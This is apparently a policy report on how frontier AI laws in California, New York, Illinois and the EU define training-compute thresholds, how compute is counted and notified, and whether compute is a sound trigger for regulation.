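# Thresholds, safety limits and audit trails for frontier AI in law: definition, verification and enforcement

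## What a threshold-and-records regime consists of

A threshold-and-records regime is a set of legal rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The rules begin to apply at a threshold, usually an amount of computation used to build one model. Above it, the company has to assess certain risks, publish how it manages them, report serious incidents and keep documents that an outsider can examine. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted rules of this kind since 2024. Some proposals would also set numerical safety limits by law and require records that nobody can alter unnoticed. The parts of such a regime differ in whether they exist in law, only as working technology, or only as proposals.

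### Models and the companies around them

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these weights. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A long first stage, called pre-training, gives the model general ability. Shorter stages then prepare it for use, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Inference means running the finished model. A user sends a prompt, and the model produces a response using weights that normally stay fixed after training.

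A single response takes far less computation than a training run. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that over the life of a popular model, inference for hundreds of millions of users can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. Inference is spread over many machines and many months, while training takes place over a shorter period, usually inside one supercomputer, before anyone outside the company has used the model. Training is therefore the natural place for a threshold if the aim is to find a powerful model before release.

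In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one near the best available. The American state laws use a narrower definition. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines it as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That many operations would take 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, roughly four months. This definition can exclude a model near the best available if its training took 9 × 10^25 operations, while still covering a mediocre model that took 2 × 10^26, even as the field advances.

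Three kinds of company matter here. If a firm trains a model on chips rented from a cloud company, and a bank builds a customer-service assistant on that model, the firm is the developer, the cloud company is the compute provider, and the bank is the deployer. This report uses "deployer" in the EU's sense from here on, although the EU calls the developer a "provider". In SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party.

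SB 53 places duties only on the developer, not on the bank or the cloud company. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, so it cannot wait until the run finishes to check whether the law applies. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have put obligations on compute providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

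### The parts of a regime

Any regime of this type needs five parts, all of which road haulage regulation has had for decades: a trigger that determines who is covered, a duty, a record that shows whether the covered party met the duty, a check on the record, and a sanction.

In the EU, lorries above 3.5 tonnes generally carry a tachograph, a sealed device that logs driving time, speed and distance. The vehicle's weight determines whether the rules apply. The main rule limits drivers to nine hours of driving a day, or ten on two days a week, and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. Inspectors read the logs at the roadside or at the operator's premises, and violations lead to fines. If a log shows ten hours and forty minutes of driving in one day, the inspector can establish a violation without judging whether the driver was tired.

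Two features of this arrangement carry over to AI. First, weight is an easy way to find the vehicles worth watching, though it does not measure fatigue or danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* defends the use of training compute on the same grounds, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Second, a sealed log can still be wrong. Some drivers have put a magnet on the gearbox sensor so that the device logs rest while the lorry is moving. The false entry is recorded without anyone altering the log, so a check that covers only the log will miss it.

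Illinois has the most complete threshold-and-records regime of any American state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million. A developer's central duty is to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The record consists of that framework, a transparency report for each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents (a defined list of serious harms and failures of control). An independent auditor checks compliance once a year, and the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

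The Illinois scheme, though, differs from the tachograph rules in who sets the limit and who makes the record. The developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so there is no equivalent of the nine hours. It also chooses its own safeguards, and must then keep to what it wrote. The numbers in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) describe the harm that a developer must consider, not a performance standard that a model can pass or fail.

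The developer also produces the record, which is a set of documents rather than the output of a sealed device. The Illinois Act requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and to supply its risk summaries in machine-readable form. But the Act provides no way to prove that the kept copy is the original. Engineers have a tool for this, the tamper-evident log, which exposes later changes but cannot prevent them.

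This is not necessarily a defect. Regulators could settle on a figure for driving hours because people understood fatigue and had long experience of road accidents. Experience with frontier models is short, and the technology changes every year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. According to the report, SB 53 responds by leaving companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims.

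This is a good argument against fixing numbers prematurely, but it is only as strong as the verification behind it, and California's SB 53 provides little. CSIS notes that legislators added an outside-evaluator requirement to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before passage. The statute still requires companies to disclose the extent of third-party involvement, but a company can comply by reporting that there was none.

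### Two meanings of "parameter"

Engineers call a model's weights its parameters, so a "trillion-parameter model" has a trillion weights. The Californian and Illinois statutes use the word this way, defining a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model". In regulation, a parameter is a limit that a rule sets, such as nine hours for a lorry driver. A hypothetical AI rule might allow a model's safeguards to fail on at most one in 10,000 test requests for help with a biological weapon.

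Confusing the two meanings of "parameter" can be harmful, because a law "limiting the parameters of frontier models" could either ban models above a certain size or cap how often their safeguards fail, and the two policies would harm different people. From here on, "parameter" is short for "safety parameter" and has the regulatory meaning unless the text states otherwise, while the numbers inside a model are called "weights".

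### The instruments and their status in December 2026

Six instruments come up repeatedly. In order of date:

- Executive Order 14110 (United States): President Biden issued it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025.
- EU AI Act: the European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024. It is in force; its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine the providers of those models began a year later.
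- SB 1047 (California): the legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It never became law.
- SB 53 (California): Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027.
- RAISE Act (New York): Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
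- SB 315 (Illinois): Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties wait until 1 January 2028.

So in December 2026 only the EU's Act and SB 53 are actually in operation.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls the executive order the "first living example of a compute threshold". The order based reporting duties on training compute, and although it is no longer in force, the state laws use its figure of 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. It treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider can show otherwise, and providers of such models have extra duties. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

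SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, was more demanding than SB 53 and included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom convened an expert working group after the veto to draft a policy framework, and the legislature cited the group's principles in SB 53's opening findings. The California Department of Technology's page on the statute, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, describes a yearly review of how the law defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

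New York's law changed substantially between its two signings. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), the December 2025 text combined the 10^26 figure with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million. Hochul signed that text but objected in her memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, which uses California's revenue threshold instead of the cost test. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 are therefore unreliable on who is covered. The state has already opened a portal where large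 developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The Illinois dates are also easy to get wrong. SB 315 imposes no audit duty before 2028, but the same article by The Paypers mentions the audits alongside a start date of early 2027. On Davis Wright Tremaine's interpretation in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the provisions that begin in 2027 are the whistleblower protection and a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its owners to the state. The sections on transparency reports and incident reports have no start date of their own, so they presumably also take effect on the general date of 1 January 2027.

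Lawyers disagree about how far the three state laws amount to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, since a developer that offers its models across the country will operate in all three states. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard", mainly because its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. The first view is right at least about what triggers the laws, because all three use the same compute and revenue figures.

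Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute that would replace the state laws. The nearest candidate is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill that also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects make up most of what the state laws contain. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

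## How training compute is defined and counted

A developer must know what counts toward a model's training compute to tell whether any of these laws applies. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP per second for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP.

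A chip can hold each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations it can do per second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation the same, whatever its precision. SB 53 also counts integer operations, so a developer cannot stay below its threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that ignoring precision loses little information about a model's performance, because a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations.

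The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and they explain how to count compute in far more detail than any of the state laws.

### The three legal figures

The table shows how many chips would be needed to reach each figure in 29 days if every chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The last column relies on Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

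| Training compute | Legal effect | Chips needed for 29 days | Known models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: indicates a general-purpose model | 100 | At least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10,000 | 33, with 22 more uncertain (mid-2025) |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois: frontier model | 100,000 | Two, and probably a third |

The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which a small company cannot easily test. The Commission wanted a condition that is simple to check, so it presumes a model is general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Evidence about the model can override this test in either direction.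 For example, the rules exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, but they cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

According to the Commission, 10^23 is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. Its examples show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. A language model with only 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another, with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the Act was not meant to cover the smaller models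 on which the draft was based, which academic and non-profit groups had built for research.

Counts of models above a compute threshold are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. For 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, plus 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. That list stops around mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Many entries are estimates made outside the company. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers the compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure.

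Public data are even thinner above 10^26. They contain xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a third, but Epoch marks its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 as speculative. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a conservative scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. Much of the gap between the three models listed here and the projected 30 is probably due to developers disclosing less than they used to.

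### Two ways to measure

Erben and colleagues set out two methods. The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and the run achieves 40% of that peak. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run uses 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

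Utilisation is the least certain number in this formula. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, so language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of their peak speed. At 25%, the same 50,000 chips would perform 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, leaving the model just short of the American threshold.

The parameter method starts from the model:

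training compute = 6 × active weights × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight that training takes for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight takes about four more. With 400 billion active weights and 60 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

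The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many sub-networks. A model with two trillion weights that uses 400 billion of them per token has the same training compute as an ordinary model of 400 billion weights trained on the same data.

In this example the two methods differ by about 8%. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 real models for which both were possible. The short formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the training texts, but this rarely changes the result much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

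The hardware method counts all the compute used on the developer's own chips together, so it doesn't show how much each technique used. It also misses work done on other companies' chips, such as when another company's model generates training data that the developer buys. The parameter method can itemise each stage, but it requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture and the size of its dataset, which are commercial secrets. The study proposes that developers report both figures and that the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 1.5 × 10^26 in the example, be compared with the threshold. A regulator checking a declared figure could also start with any large gap between the two.

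The Commission is less demanding. A provider may choose any method, as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of that threshold, and six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates in this range. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method or a margin of error.

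### What "cumulative" includes

Both formulas are easy to apply once someone has decided which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for later work. The model is a frontier model in California if everything counts, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but not if only pre-training counts. The same problem arises at the EU's threshold with 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for later work.

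The EU Act and SB 53 describe the total differently. The EU Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which recital 111 says covers activities and methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. From this the European Commission derives a general rule that all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities counts. SB 53 instead lists the stages to count, which are the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Both laws therefore include later training, but they can differ on most other compute.

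| What the extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP paid for | EU, under the guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data kept private | Counts, rejected samples included | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data available to the public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate "teacher" model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
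| Experiments and abandoned runs | Do not count | Not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. A rule that counted only the compute used to adjust weights would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the games depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training a different program. The Commission's general rule would also count the search, although it excludes the compute used to train the separate model that scores the attempts.

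This stage used to take too little compute to matter. By the study's rough estimate, fine-tuning added about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, training after pre-training took about 20% of the total. The share in the test case is similar, with 2 × 10^25 operations making up 18% of the total, so a developer in this position is no longer unusual.

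Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The Commission counts the computation used to produce it, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts publicly accessible data because it may be indistinguishable from anything else on the internet. A developer just above the threshold could therefore publish its synthetic dataset and exclude the computation from its total, though its competitors could then use the data. Erben and colleagues would exempt all synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, but they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it. In California, whether this computation counts is an open question. A developer could argue that generating data comes before the "training run" and is not part of it.

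Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher but counts the computation used to generate private data for the student. Generating data takes about two operations per active weight per token, so a teacher with 400 billion active weights needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, less than 1% of the 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP used to train it. The student can therefore gain much of the teacher's ability while staying far below the threshold. If the teacher's training were counted in full, every small model distilled from a frontier model would count as a frontier model. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to count only a share of it, because nobody can say how much of the student's ability is due to which part of the teacher's training.

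AI companies use a large part of their computing power for experiments and abandoned runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who says that companies put a lot of their total compute into finding out which training recipes work best. The Commission excludes the compute used for this work when the work improves the final model only through what the staff learned from it. So if the developer in the test case had abandoned a run after 2 × 10^25 FLOP and started again from scratch, its total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it had kept the weights from the abandoned run and continued training from them, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, because those weights are part of the final model.

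The guidelines and the study differ most on how to count compute when a developer combines existing models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them as the sub-networks of one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission counts the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten amounts, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but had seen no sign that anyone was doing so.

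To reduce paperwork for developers, the study also proposes exempting operations from detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. In the test case, the later training makes up 18%, so it would qualify, and a developer could present the model as having used only 9 × 10^25 operations. The hardware estimate would still include the omitted operations, which is a good reason to require both estimates. The study regards errors of this size as tolerable for a threshold that works in steps of ten. This is true for most models, but the exemption would matter for those near the threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not include this exemption.

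### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that trains the model further becomes the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10^25, so a company that modifies the model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP does not become a provider. The threshold is relative because training on the same additional data takes more compute in a larger model, and a fixed figure would have treated modifiers of small models more leniently. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as forward-looking.

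If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and at a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For a model with systemic risk, the same addition of 2 × 10^25 is now six times the limit, so the company becomes a provider because the original developer did not disclose its figure. A modifier therefore has a strong interest in making a defensible estimate.

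A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of provider duties, including assessing risks and notifying the Commission.

The guidelines don't explain how to treat a model that several companies modify in turn. If a second company adds another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the model, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, yet neither company has added a third of the compute used to train the model it received. The gap is narrow because the original provider's duties continue throughout.

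SB 53 sets no fraction. Its wording adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a company that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify another developer's 9 × 10^25 FLOP model has arguably produced a frontier model, even though the original was not one. Read literally, the wording would also cover a company that lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 FLOP. Coverage then depends largely on what counts as "material" and on whether a company that fine-tunes a model has "trained" it. In any case, the heavier duties would apply only to large frontier developers.

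### When the developer must notify

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition usually comes first, because training runs this large are planned in advance. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and to notify if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total during training and after release. The notice states the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it was estimated. A provider may argue in the same notice that its model does not pose systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

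When exactly does a company "know"? Erben and colleagues lay out the stages of a typical project:

- 3 to 12 months before training, the company plans its infrastructure and has only a rough idea of the model.
- 1 to 3 months before, it settles the architecture and the approximate amount of data.
- 2 to 6 weeks before, it runs small experiments to predict how the full model will behave.
- In the last two weeks, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips.
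- Training then takes 2 to 6 months.

Earlier notice gives the regulator more time but less reliable information. The study recommends giving notice when the company commits its resources, since by then the estimate is reliable and the company has not yet used most of the compute. It is inconsistent about when this happens. The detailed chapter puts it between a few days and two weeks before training, while the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another.

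The two-week deadline runs from the day a company commits its chips, so the Commission may hear of a model only after training has begun, though still long before the model is finished. If a company commits its chips on 1 March and starts training on 8 March, the deadline falls on 15 March, a week into the run. An early notice also reveals little about risk, because there is no model to test yet. The study therefore suggests further submissions when training ends and when the developer has finalised the model.

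This scheme assumes that training has a beginning. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, so that compute accumulates without the developer ever committing to a run at one particular moment. For such cases, the study proposes tying the notice to the decision to adopt a training plan that will cross the threshold within a set period. SB 53 has no comparable requirement to announce a training run.

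### How a threshold changes

The three figures differ in how easy they are to change. The Commission can revise the 10^23 figure by rewriting its own guidelines, as it did between the draft and the final text. To change the 10^25 figure, it must adopt a delegated act, a binding measure that the AI Act empowers it to make. The 10^26 figure is set in state statutes, so California's Department of Technology can recommend a different figure, but only the legislature can enact it.

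A regulator might lower a threshold because better training methods produce the same ability from less compute. It might raise the threshold if society learns to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous, or if it has more models than it can examine. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, in about 17 months a threshold that catches only the largest models today will also catch models trained with a tenth as much compute as the largest.

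Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number a regulator could realistically examine, rather than models above a fixed level of ability. In their executive summary, they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But they also write there that the right threshold is unclear and that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on the regulator's aims, and they propose no new figure in the chapter on setting the threshold. The study is the work of outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted it as its position.

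Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would sharply reduce the number of models covered. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25, and 23 of the 25 with numerical estimates are below 10^26. But the new threshold would soon miss the study's own target. If Epoch's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is roughly right, the threshold will cover more than 20 by then, though some will be older models that are no longer among the most advanced.

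A threshold that adjusts automatically would avoid this. One option in the study is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would now be 5 × 10^25, based on Grok 4. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year to exceed a tenth of the largest run by 2030, close to the number that the study proposes regulators examine. But because the threshold would depend on the largest known run, developers would not know in advance where it will be, and a company could raise it for everyone by announcing a very large run, or hold it down by not disclosing one. An automatic threshold also takes no account of better training methods. For both reasons, the study leans towards a permanent expert body that reviews the threshold continuously, and its summary adds a formal review twice a year. Compute is growing four- to five-fold annually, so even a threshold reviewed every six months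 would have to allow for a doubling before the next review.

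## Whether training compute is a sound trigger

Counting training compute is worth the effort only if the count helps a regulator find the models that could do serious harm. The first full statements of the case for it came from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, and from Pistillo and co-authors in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. Each work lists six advantages of compute, most of which fit into an argument with four premises:

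1. A model trained with more compute is generally more capable.
2. A more capable model can generally do more harm.
3. The developer knows the amount of compute before release and can tell the regulator.
4. Compute is harder to misstate than the alternatives, such as test scores.

If all four hold, a compute threshold is a good way to choose which models to examine before release. Most of the dispute is about the word "generally". Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute but call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. On their account, compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8, to take an illustrative figure, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

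### Compute and capability

Researchers measure a language model's error on text it has not seen, which they call test loss. Scaling laws describe how this error falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a simple version:

test loss is proportional to (training compute)^−0.15

Using ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71. The real improvement is smaller, because the formula leaves out the error that no amount of training can remove.

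A model's abilities follow compute less smoothly than its average error does. During the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, scores jumped well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The jumps would still matter to a regulator, because an attack that nearly works does far less damage than one that works. Compute can therefore predict a model's average error quite well without predicting when a particular ability will appear.

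*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute has become a poor guide even to general ability. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, did worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many weights. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion weights scored below the best model under that size. These comparisons are based on weights rather than operations, and the smaller model in each pair is also newer. They are good evidence that developers get more out of a given amount of compute each year, but weaker evidence that compute fails to rank models of the same age by ability.

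*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in two years with between 2.8 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower figure is below even the EU's threshold.

Small developers may not gain efficiency at the same rate as large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by finding models that match an earlier model's ability with record-low compute, but it had too few data to tell whether the rate depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with experiments. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual improvements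 from a small model, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of less than 10 of this gain, and other published work explained a further factor of less than 10. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

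This weakens the fear that anyone with a few chips will soon match today's frontier models. It is less relevant to a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, because the gains are large at that scale. The experiments also used models with at most 29 million weights, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, so any conclusion about frontier models relies on a long extrapolation.

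Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by observing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception. Epoch AI found that it probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. Such a reversal makes a law cover the weaker model and exempt the stronger one only if the threshold falls between their compute totals. Compute still separates more capable models from less capable ones well when they date from the same year and their totals differ by a factor of a hundred, but it is unreliable when the totals differ by a factor of two or three.

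### Capability and harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models can do more harm. People can misuse them for more dangerous purposes, and people rely on them more, so a failure does more damage. But the harm also depends on how many people want to attack, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes. A model that is dangerous this year may be less so once hospitals and power companies improve their defences.

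Narrow models are the hardest case for a compute threshold. MegaSyn is a tool that designs molecules for new medicines. Researchers reversed its goal so that it looked for the most toxic molecules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recounts that MegaSyn then produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Someone would still have to make these molecules before they could be used as weapons, but MegaSyn shows that a model can have a dangerous ability without being generally capable.

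MegaSyn therefore shows that a model below the threshold can be dangerous, but this is consistent with the claim that models above the threshold deserve a closer look, which is all the four premises are meant to support. A lower threshold would not bring MegaSyn under SB 53, because the statute covers only foundation models with general output. A law aimed at tools like MegaSyn would need its own definition.

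Regulators have set lower compute thresholds for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for these models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn) reports that the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies uses 10^24 for such models and 10^25 for others.

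Heim and Koessler doubt that training compute thresholds work for specialised biological tools. These tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many developers. Their abilities also depend more on data quality, and researchers have not established scaling laws for the tools. A regulator would also have the problem of checking how much of a mixed dataset was biological.

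Hooker raises a different kind of harm. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, and both problems appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler answer that rules on privacy, copyright or discrimination should apply to every general-purpose model or to particular uses, regardless of training compute, as much of the EU's AI Act does. This is reasonable, but it narrows the argument for thresholds to rare, large-scale harms, for which there is the least evidence on how risk rises with capability.

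### What a developer knows before release

Training compute can be estimated from the training plan, before there is a model to test or any users to count. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a low chip rental price of $1.80 an hour, and a company spending that much has good reason to estimate its compute in advance. An early estimate also lets the developer strengthen its defences against theft of the weights before training starts.

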